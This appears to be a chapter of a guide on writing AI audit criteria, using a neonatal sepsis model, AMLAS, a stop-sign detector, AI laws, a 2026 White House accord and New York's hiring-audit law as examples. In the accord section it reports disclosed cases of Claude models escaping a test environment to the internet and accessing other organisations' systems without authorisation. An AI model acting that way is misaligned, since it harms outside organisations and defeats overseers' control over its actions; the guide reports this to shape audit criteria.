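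Other criteria check whether a safeguard is well designed, meaning that it would prevent the hazard if everything around it worked as intended. These criteria come mostly from unsafe control actions and from loss scenarios about software and sensors. The trial with the interrupted feed is one such criterion.

A well-designed safeguard may still fail in use. For example, the message "no current score" could appear on time, but on a screen that nobody looks at. Criteria on use come from the loss scenarios about people, such as a doctor misreading the output or ceasing to respond to alarms, and from the feedback arrows in the control diagram. The *STPA Handbook* warns that an arrow in the diagram means only that somebody can send an instruction or a signal, not that anyone will follow it.

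Before launch, it is difficult to test how clinicians use the alarms, because they never see them in shadow mode. A simulation is the nearest substitute. In the experiment in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, clinicians received some deliberately unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI, which an independent panel of intensive-care specialists had already confirmed were unsafe. A hospital should also have independent specialists confirm the correct answers in its simulation. Otherwise, it may count a clinician's better judgment as an error.

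Process criteria concern how the developers worked. They come from the control diagrams for data and model development, and from scenarios such as the one in which the data team never consults physicians. A typical example is "A neonatologist from outside the project reviewed the list of variables before training." These criteria are the easiest to apply early, when there is no model to test, but also the easiest to satisfy by signing a form without doing the work, so a team shouldn't rely on them alone for any hazard that could kill an infant.

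### Choosing a measure that follows the hazard

A model can score well on one measure and be nearly useless against the hazard that matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of infants have sepsis, and that a model raises an alarm for 90% of infants with sepsis (90% sensitivity) and no alarm for 90% of those without it (90% specificity). Among 1,000 infants, the model raises an alarm for 9 of the 10 with sepsis and a false alarm for 99 of the 990 without it. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or 8.3%, are correct.

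In general, if *p* is the share of infants with sepsis:

share of alarms that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

The result depends heavily on *p*, which developers can change without noticing. In the matched data behind the real sepsis model, 16% of the infants had sepsis. On such data, the imaginary model would be right in 64% of its alarms. A team that expected the same share on the ward would greatly overestimate how often the alarms are right there. For half of its alarms to be right when 1% of infants have sepsis, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

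Overall accuracy would be an even worse choice. The imaginary model classifies 90% of the 1,000 infants correctly, but an alarm that never sounds would classify 99% correctly.

The measure should therefore depend on the hazard. For C3, late diagnosis, the relevant measures are sensitivity and how long before the doctor suspects sepsis the warning comes. For C2, in which a doctor wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the share of alarms that are correct is more informative. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a 2019 model with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%. The model rarely flags patients without sepsis, but it misses about three out of four patients who have it.

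Alarm fatigue also links the two hazards. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, trace delayed treatment to frequent false alarms. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, the right compromise between early warning and correct alarms depends on a ward's resources and routines, so developers shouldn't choose it without the clinicians.

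### Six criteria for the sepsis system

The table applies this to the sepsis project. The pass marks are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one and decide how much evidence to require.

| No. | Hazard | Requirement | Measure and pass mark | Evidence | Stage and owner | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D4 | The training data contain no variable that exists because a clinician suspected sepsis | Such variables found by an outside neonatologist: 0 | The list of variables with the reviewer's notes | Data; head of the data team | Delete the variable and rebuild the data before training |
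| 2 | M1 (poor performance), C3 | The model gives warning before doctors suspect sepsis | Infants with sepsis who trigger an alarm before suspicion: at least 60%, with at most three alarms a day | Log of a replay of whole hospital stays that the team did not use for training | Training; lead data scientist | Change the inputs or the threshold and repeat the replay |
| 3 | C2 | Alarms are right often enough to justify a doctor's visit | Alarms followed by confirmed sepsis within two days: at least 20% | Alarm log from shadow mode, compared with later diagnoses | Integration; lead neonatologist | Keep the alarms hidden from clinicians, raise the threshold and repeat criterion 2 |
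| 4 | C3 | The system gives no score based on old readings | Time to the message "no current score": at most three minutes in all 20 trials | Video and software log | Integration; monitor engineer | Keep the alarm off until all 20 trials succeed |
| 5 | C1 (misunderstood output) | Clinicians know that silence does not rule out sepsis | Clinicians who examine a simulated sick infant although no alarm has sounded: at least 95% | Observers' notes from the simulation | Before release; head of ward training | Repeat the training, and redesign the display if many clinicians make the same mistake |
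| 6 | M3 | Every retrained version passes the earlier criteria before use | Versions in use without a full set of results: 0 | Register of versions, compared with the audit records | Updates; clinical safety officer | Restore the last version that passed |

Criteria 2 and 3 measure outcomes, criterion 4 assesses the design of a safeguard, and criterion 5 assesses its use. Criteria 1 and 6 concern the development process.

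The same version of the model has to pass criteria 2 and 3 with the same threshold. Otherwise, the developers could pass one with a low threshold that catches enough cases and the other with a high threshold that avoids false alarms, even if no single threshold would pass both.

Shadow mode is particularly useful for checking criterion 3. Once clinicians can see the alarms, an alarm may prompt a blood test or a diagnosis, which would make the alarms look more accurate than they are.

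### How AMLAS links hazards to data and training

A criterion such as "at least 60%" doesn't specify what data to collect or how to train the model. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to link such criteria to data collection and training. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. During the build, the team also puts together a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

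In the first stage, safety engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet. They state these requirements without reference to any particular technology, for example "warn staff before sepsis becomes obvious". In the second stage, they translate them into requirements that a developer can train and test for. Some concern performance, such as sensitivity, and others concern robustness, meaning that the model must keep performing well when conditions vary. For the sepsis model, these conditions might include gestational age, the make of the monitor and how often sensors come loose.

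The third stage derives requirements for the data, which cover four properties:

- Relevance is how well the data match the place of use. Records from adult patients would be a poor basis for a model of preterm infants.
- Accuracy covers measurements and labels. For a skin-cancer classifier, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, suggest that at least three experts check each image and label it cancerous if in doubt.
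- Balance means having enough examples of each class, including rare ones such as infants with sepsis.
- Completeness means that the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirements.

The developers then train candidate models, log the reasons for their decisions and choose a model using internal test data. The fifth stage, verification, is independent of development and uses data the developers have not seen. These data should contain more than the usual number of difficult cases, so the results can't also be used to estimate everyday performance. In the last stage, the team tests the model on the equipment that will run it and monitors whether its assumptions remain true.

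These links can help the auditor trace a failure to its cause. If verification shows that the sepsis model misses most cases in infants born at 25 weeks, the auditor can go back to the robustness requirement and then to the completeness of the data. The auditor may find that nobody required data on such infants, which is a gap in the criteria, or that the team never collected the data the criteria required, which is a nonconformity.

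AMLAS covers the machine-learning component and leaves much of the system to other methods. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* criticizes AMLAS and a similar approach for not fully addressing how clinicians and AI make a diagnosis together. A hospital that used only AMLAS could easily miss criterion 5. Paterson and colleagues also focus on conventional supervised models rather than large language models, whose uses and conditions are much harder to list in advance. They list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

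*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The paper defined four hazardous decisions in measurable terms. One was giving no blood-pressure drug and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour to a patient whose mean arterial pressure was below 55 mmHg.

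The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for the four hazardous decisions. Human clinicians had made one of these decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 records. The original model did so in 20,079 records and the retrained model in 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. This shows that a hazard can become a training objective, but it is weak evidence that patients would be safer, because the researchers counted, in the training data, the same decisions they had trained the model to avoid.

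The definitions of unsafe actions are also debatable. By the low-pressure definition, clinicians acted unsafely in 54% of the cases where it applied, and tended to do so with less ill patients. Some had probably decided that the patient could tolerate low blood pressure. When experienced doctors break a rule more often than they follow it, the auditor should check whether the rule is sound before concluding that the doctors were wrong.

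### A worked example with stop signs

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) sets out a complete chain of requirements and tests for a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. The example follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Under this specification, each detailed safety requirement must be traceable to a requirement on the whole AI system or to a cause of error. Data requirements must in turn be traceable to the safety requirements, and every test needs a pass/fail criterion.

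Engineers start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They use this and the number of signs on a typical route to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they also work out how many frames the car needs, and how far away it must detect the sign to brake comfortably. This leads to three requirements. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

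Hawkins converts these into a single machine-learning requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. The model must reach 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and obstruction. Five data requirements follow, and the team checked its dataset against them. The dataset had about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all taken in Germany, so the team removed signs that do not apply in the UK. It also had too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones.

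An auditor could still find several weak links:

- The detector could meet the 95% requirement by recognising 19 signs in every frame and never seeing the twentieth. The criterion should apply to each sign as well as to all frames together.
- One data requirement calls for every viable combination of conditions. The published ranges give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each class of sign must appear in all of them, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations will never occur on a road, but somebody has to list the ones that can.
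- Another requires equal numbers of images for each sign. Several wildlife warnings were too rare, so the team merged them into one class. This may be perfectly sensible, but it does not meet the requirement as written, and the team should have changed the requirement openly.
- The model is supposed to spot signs in fog as well as a competent driver. In the test, it kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5. To connect the two, somebody has to establish how much real fog that represents and how well drivers see through it.

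Shahbeigi and colleagues deal with the problem of the twentieth sign in their example of a camera that keeps a car in its lane. The chance of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. They use this requirement to derive a limit on persistent errors: the estimate of the car's sideways position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row.

Later in their chain, the accuracy requirement does not follow from the error calculation. Because errors tend to persist from frame to frame, they calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They argue that other safeguards and test results make up for the difference, but the paper contains no calculation to show that the safeguards are good enough.

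The paper also mistakenly reuses the limit of 0.66 metres as a limit on the mean *squared* error, which should be in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, so a model could pass while exceeding the tolerance that the requirement came from. Even so, the paper shows the value of traceability. It numbers each requirement and records the reason for each link, so a reader can find where the links fail in an afternoon.

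### Common faults

The most common fault in audit criteria is probably untestable wording, which often comes from the hazard itself. M1 in the sepsis analysis is that the model "does not meet performance requirements", and inverting it produces the criterion that the model must meet its performance requirements. The *STPA Handbook* warns against the same circularity in hazards such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight". Mechanically inverting D1 would be worse, because a missing "not" in the published list makes it a hazard that the training data *do* comply with privacy regulations. The resulting criterion would require the data to violate those regulations.

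Numerical criteria can also be ambiguous. Hawkins's version of the false-detection requirement is that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99%". This could mean that false detections must occur in less than 1% of frames, or that they may occur in up to 99%. Paterson and colleagues word the same requirement unambiguously. Imrie and colleagues' requirement that a vehicle must not hit an obstacle "with probability of 0.1" has a similar problem. A simple precaution is to ask two people, separately, to describe a result that would fail the criterion. If they disagree, the criterion needs rewriting.

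Some criteria are not linked to any hazard in the analysis. A team might require an AUC of 0.80 because its software calculates AUC automatically and 0.80 seems like a good score. Checking such a criterion takes time, and passing it may reassure people about a danger that it does not measure. The auditor should ask which hazard the criterion addresses. The answer may reveal a hazard that the analysis missed. If the criterion comes from a law or a company promise instead, the record should name that source. If it has neither a hazard nor another source, the team should delete it.

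Hazards with no criterion are more dangerous and harder to notice, because a list of criteria doesn't show what is missing. The auditor therefore has to start from the hazards and look for the criteria for each. The six sepsis criteria fail this check because they cover only six of the 13 hazards that Rismani and colleagues list. They omit breaches of privacy rules, unbalanced data, mislabelled data, too little data, a model that nobody can interpret, inadequate checks of interpretability, and inadequate checks of privacy and fairness.

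Some gaps can be closed without a new test. For the hazard of an uninterpretable model, it may be enough to record that the model is linear and that a named person has confirmed that the ward's doctors can follow its weights. But nobody has given a reason for leaving out fairness, and the model could miss far more cases in one group of infants than in another and still pass all six criteria.

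## Adding criteria from laws, standards and company commitments

The six sepsis criteria leave out privacy and fairness, but the hospital has legal duties on both. An auditor therefore also needs criteria from outside the hazard analysis. For the largest AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use the company's own safety and security policies, the regulations that apply to it, and industry best practices.

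A developer can break a rule without making harm more likely, for example by losing a document it had to keep, and the auditor has to record that breach too. Outside rules can also point to hazards that the team overlooked, because the people who wrote the rules had other projects in mind.

### What the main sources require

The table shows the position in early December 2026. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

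| Source | Whom it binds | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A risk-management process that runs for the system's whole life | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | For the most capable models, a safety framework, risk assessments and a report on each model | Published July 2025 |
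| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | A management system for AI, with risk assessments, impact assessments and internal audits | Published December 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework from the larger companies, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
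| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, plus an independent audit every year | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Usually tests for dangerous capabilities, and stronger safeguards if a model has them | Set by each company, which can revise it |
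| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026, with first deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |

Only the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 are likely to matter to the hospital. Software that helps diagnose an infection usually counts as a medical device, which is a regulated product, so the hospital should probably plan for August 2028.

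EU legislators postponed both AI Act dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A system that conforms to these "harmonised standards" counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the Act. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only gained the EU time.

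### Which requirements an auditor can use

Article 9 requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must reduce these risks until what remains is "acceptable", a standard that an auditor can't check against a log file. They must also test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. This duty is the most useful one because an auditor can easily check whether the sepsis team wrote down its 60% threshold before it saw the results. The Act doesn't specify a figure, so the team still needs the hazard analysis to choose one.

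The code of practice has a similar gap, because companies that sign its safety chapter define their own risk levels and explain which they will accept. Following the code also gives them less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, since it creates no presumption that they comply with the Act. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

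ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to audit because it concerns how an organisation works. An auditor can check whether the hospital carried out a risk assessment, acted on it and had management review the results. But each organisation sets its own risk criteria, so two hospitals could both be certified while accepting very different rates of missed cases.

The state laws are precise about deadlines. To check whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours, an auditor needs two timestamps and an agreed definition of an incident. SB 53 is much less precise about risks. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but developers choose those thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage,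 in a single incident. A chatbot whose bad medical advice hurts its users one at a time would probably fall outside this definition.

However, SB 53 turns some company promises into legal duties. A large developer that breaks its published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The auditor should therefore use the version that was in force when the company made the decision under review. Otherwise, the company could release a model that breaks a promise and pass the audit by relaxing the promise afterwards.

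Many company promises have to be made more specific before an auditor can check them. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that could "significantly" help a beginner make a biological weapon. Somebody has to specify the task, who counts as a beginner, what beginners could do without the model, and how large an improvement counts as significant. If the company does this after testing the model, it can choose definitions under which the model doesn't need the extra safeguards.

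### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The Accord is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the heads of six companies. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

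The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, so the Accord covers development. They name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The auditor would therefore judge a company against its own intentions, and a company that intends to check one conversation in a million would conform if it did so.

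The original text contained no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

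An auditor can check most of these deadlines against a contract or a calendar. But the companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. An auditor hired in December should ask for the draft standards immediately and object to anything untestable while it is still easy to change. The Accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor.

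One of the companies' promises, to keep their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in ways that nobody intended, is already close to a criterion. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A usable criterion might read, "In all test runs this quarter, the network log shows no connection to a system outside the approved list." The auditor would also have to confirm that the log records every connection and that someone competent approved the list.

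### How far criteria for frontier models have come

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. As a remedy, they proposed letting auditors define metrics and criteria themselves, instead of only validating the approach a company has already chosen.

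Progress since then has mostly concerned processes. The EU's new standard covers quality management, and under the Accord, each company writes its own minimum standards. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that insures AI risks, have a more technical scheme. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance. An auditor of a frontier model therefore still has to write many of the detailed criteria, particularly for hazards that no company has promised to control.

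### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried taking audit criteria from law alone. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people, and its final rules took effect in July 2023. An independent auditor must calculate how the tool's results differ by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

The main measure is the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its candidates that the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose a tool assesses 200 men and selects 60, or 30%, and assesses 150 women and selects 33, or 22%:

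impact ratio for women = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

Under US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 has long been a warning sign, so this tool would deserve a closer look. But the gap could still be due to chance. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which here gives 0.08 / 0.048, or about 1.7. Statisticians usually look for at least 1.96. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.73, but the test result would rise to about 5.3, making chance a very poor explanation.

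For tools that give scores, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. In either case, the auditor needs to know how employers use the tool. If the tool ranks applicants, and recruiters rarely look beyond the first page of results, "selected" should probably mean appearing on that page.

The law requires an employer to have an audit from the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. It doesn't require the tool to pass the audit, as Lam and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 can satisfy the audit requirement, although the employer could still be violating other laws against discrimination.

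Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and the required notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool.

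Official enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The impact ratio would also be a bad criterion for the sepsis model, because an alarm helps an infant only if the infant is ill, whereas selection helps any job applicant. Suppose the alarm sounds for 20 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls, so the ratio is 1.0. Ten infants in each group have sepsis, and the alarm sounds for nine of these boys but only four of these girls. The hazard is a late diagnosis, so the auditor has to compare the shares of sepsis cases that the model detects, which are 90% for boys and 40% for girls.

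### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues tried to build a more demanding audit around the New York law. In their "criterion audit," independent external auditors, who are trained and accredited, determine whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other framework. The criteria are public, and the system has to satisfy all of them. The auditors publish at least part of the results.

The audit has five steps. The auditor learns how the system works, reviews documents from the company, verifies that the evidence is true, publishes a report and certifies the outcome. Verification might involve reading original messages or watching an employee repeat a calculation. The auditor can test the system directly or review tests the company has already done. Direct testing makes rubber-stamping less likely, but reviewing existing tests is cheaper when the company has many systems and its own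 audit team.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for the New York law. Eight cover the statistics. For example, the company has to define which tool and dataset it analysed, justify what it counts as a positive outcome, and disclose any settings that affect the results. If it leaves out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, it has to explain why and still publish that group's size and rate. Three criteria require someone to be accountable for bias, with clear duties and evidence that they carried them out. The last three require a proper risk assessment.

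The criteria on accountability and risk assessment go beyond the law, which covers only a calculation. They improve the audit, since a ratio alone doesn't show whether anybody at the company can change the product. But another firm could leave them out, charge less and still produce an audit that satisfies the law.

Even the stricter version sets no limit on unfairness. If a group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the company has to justify the disadvantage but doesn't have to remove it. A company could pass all 14 criteria with a tool that selects women at half the rate of men, provided the auditor accepts its explanation. A certificate from such an audit is mainly evidence that the company measured bias properly and has someone in charge of it.

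Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits. This gives them practical experience, but also an interest in seeing audits spread. They describe the commercial pressures openly, but present no evidence that audited tools became fairer.

### Merging the two lists

The auditor, or a compliance officer whose work the auditor checks, first splits each outside source into single duties. "Manage risks throughout the system's life" is too broad to match with anything, but "test against thresholds set in advance" is specific enough. They then record each duty's exact source and version, whether it is binding or voluntary, and when it takes effect. A lawyer should confirm which duties apply, because an engineer could easily misjudge, for example, whether a hospital's own software counts as a medical device.

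The next step is to look for a hazard that each duty would help to prevent. Some duties and some hazards will have no match. The table applies this step to a few duties from the AI Act and to PLOT4ai, a set of 86 cards with questions about threats from AI. *Auditing AI systems in practice* includes PLOT4ai among its checklists. The PLOT4ai questions are voluntary, and the decisions in the table are illustrative.

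| Duty or question | Matching hazard | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: test against thresholds set in advance | M1, poor performance, and M3, inadequate testing | Merge with criterion 2 and record the date on which the team chose 60% |
| AI Act, Article 14: enable the people in charge to stay aware of overreliance | C1, misunderstood output | Merge with criterion 5 |
| AI Act, Article 10: examine the data for bias | Inadequate checks of privacy and fairness | Add a criterion on the share of cases caught in each group of infants |
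| AI Act, Article 9: consider foreseeable misuse | None | Add the hazard that doctors use the model on full-term babies. The software must refuse to score infants born after 32 weeks |
| PLOT4ai: can people with disabilities use the interface? | None | Add the hazard that a nurse with hearing loss misses an alarm. The alarm must also be visible |
| AI Act, Article 48: attach the CE mark | None | Keep as a legal check, with the marked product as evidence |
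| PLOT4ai: does the product need an age limit for users? | None | Drop, because only hospital staff use the software |
| None | C3, late diagnosis caused by alarm fatigue | Keep the limit of three alarms a day |

When a duty and a hazard match, one criterion can often cover both. If their limits for the same measure differ, the stricter limit satisfies both. For example, a frontier developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the California and New York deadlines, but it still has to send a report to each state and check each state's definition of an incident. If the measures themselves differ, as with the impact ratio and the share of sepsis cases caught, the auditor should keep two criteria.

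If a duty doesn't correspond to any hazard the team has listed, the team should revisit its hazard analysis. The sepsis analysis omits misuse, and the question about disabilities reveals another missing hazard, so the team should add both before writing the criteria. The CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules, doesn't protect an infant by itself. The hospital still has to comply, but the auditor can check the mark in minutes and spend more time on greater dangers. If a voluntary item addresses no hazard and nobody has promised to follow it, the team can drop it and record the reason.

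Hazards that no duty covers are the most likely to be neglected, because no regulator will ask about them. The auditor should keep the criteria for these hazards and weight them by the hazard's severity. General-purpose models can have a very long list of such hazards. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover false medical information, addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. An auditor who used only SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could miss most of the everyday harms.

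Sometimes two requirements conflict. To compare the model's performance across ethnic groups, the hospital needs to record ethnicity, but privacy rules limit the sensitive data it may collect. The team should ask the hospital's data-protection officer for a lawful way to do the comparison rather than quietly weaken either criterion. Perhaps a separate group could hold the sensitive data and report only the totals. If there is no lawful way, the team should record that nobody has checked this hazard, and a named manager should decide whether the project can continue.

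The team also needs to review the merged list whenever an outside source changes. A team that had copied the AI Act's original dates into its plan in 2024 would now have the wrong deadline. But the hazard begins when the system is put into use, even if the legal duty has been postponed. If the hospital switches on the alarm in 2027, the infants will need the protection a year before the law requires it.

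### Common criteria and criteria for one system

The main argument for common criteria is that they let people compare results. If each developer picks its own measure, a hospital choosing between two sepsis models may have to compare one model's AUC with the other's false-alarm rate. The hospital could compare them directly if every developer had to report the share of cases its model catches before doctors suspect sepsis, with at most three alarms a day.

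Common criteria also make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win customers. An auditor with high standards then loses business. Fixed criteria stop auditors from competing by leaving out difficult questions, but some pressure to be lenient remains because auditors still judge the evidence.

The argument for specific criteria is that harm depends on how and where people use a system. For example, the impact ratio is a reasonable measure for a hiring system but a misleading one for a sepsis system. Fixed criteria can also become a checklist, and a developer that knows the exact test can build a system to pass it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that companies could reverse-engineer their criteria, though they don't consider this an immediate concern. Brundage and colleagues want a standardised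 process in which auditors can still choose their methods and adjust the scope when problems emerge.

A sensible approach is to standardise the definitions, the core measures for each type of use and the report format, then add criteria from the system's own hazard analysis. The standard criteria for sepsis models could define what counts as an early alarm and require separate results for each group of infants. The Dutch hospital would add criteria for its own monitors and ward routines. To limit gaming, the auditor can publish the criteria but keep the test cases secret.

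## Setting pass marks and collecting enough evidence

The pass marks in the sepsis criteria, such as 60% of cases caught early, were illustrative. A real team has to justify each number and collect enough evidence to show that the system meets it. Collecting the evidence is often harder, because few infants on a ward have sepsis and the worst outcomes are even rarer.

### Ways to choose a pass mark

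A pass mark based on current practice is the easiest kind to explain. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* compares two models with NEWS2, a score that hospital staff calculate from a patient's vital signs. At thresholds where all three methods caught 42% of sepsis cases, NEWS2 gave 5.9 false alarms for every true one, and the models gave 4.1 and 2.8. A hospital that already uses NEWS2 could reasonably reject any model that gives more than 5.9 at the same detection rate.

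For the preterm infants, comparing the model with doctors is less helpful, because doctors by definition catch no cases before they suspect sepsis. A model that caught 5% would beat them. It would be fairer to compare the hours until treatment and the number of unnecessary courses of antibiotics with and without the alarm. An extra alarm could also do harm. Festor and colleagues mention a trial of a kidney-injury alert that showed possible harm in some contexts. Other models don't provide much of a standard either. *Clinical prediction models to diagnose neonatal sepsis in low-income and middle-income countries* gives a median sensitivity of 57% for models of late-onset sepsis, but the results range from 3% to 100%.

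Another method is to decide how much risk is tolerable and work backwards to the pass mark. *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score* reports that late-onset sepsis occurs in up to 15% of premature infants who weigh less than 1,500 grams, so 150 of 1,000 such infants might develop it. If the model warns early for 60% of those 150, the other 60 get no early alarm. Suppose the hospital will tolerate at most three cases in which treatment is delayed because a clinician took the lack of an alarm as reassurance. Clinicians then have to examine the infant without an alarm in at least 57 of the 60 cases, or 95%, which is the pass mark for the ward simulation in the criteria table. If the hospital would tolerate only one delay, the mark would be over 98%.

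A risk below the unacceptable level may still be higher than it needs to be. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes unacceptable risks, broadly acceptable risks, and a region in between. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, describes these regions. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE is revising its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles on tolerable risk.

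The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The organisation must reduce the risk further unless it can show that the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. In most cases inspectors compare the organisation's precautions with recognised good practice instead of doing a calculation. New technology may have no good practice to compare with, so the organisation itself has to weigh the risk against the cost.

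The Dutch hospital isn't subject to British law, but the reasoning is useful there too. Suppose adding a third vital sign to the model would cost €50,000 and raise early detection from 60% to 70%. On a ward with 24 cases a year, two or three more infants would get an early warning each year. That seems well worth €50,000, so the hospital should add the third vital sign even if the model already meets its 60% mark.

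Developers of general-purpose models also use a different kind of mark: a capability level that requires stronger safeguards. A model that reaches it hasn't failed, but the developer must take steps such as restricting access or adding monitoring before going further. The mark should be some way below the dangerous level, because users may draw out more of a model's capabilities than the testers did. It also matters whether testers measure success per attempt or over many attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

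### Who decides, and when

A data scientist can work out how many false alarms each pass mark would cause, but shouldn't decide how many missed cases are acceptable. In the sepsis project, a named hospital manager who is accountable for the risk makes that decision after hearing from doctors, nurses and parents. With a general-purpose model, most of the people at risk are outside the company, so the company shouldn't set the mark alone. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to let auditors define criteria would help, but somebody other than the auditor should then approve the numbers, because auditors are unlikely to find fault with a mark they set themselves.

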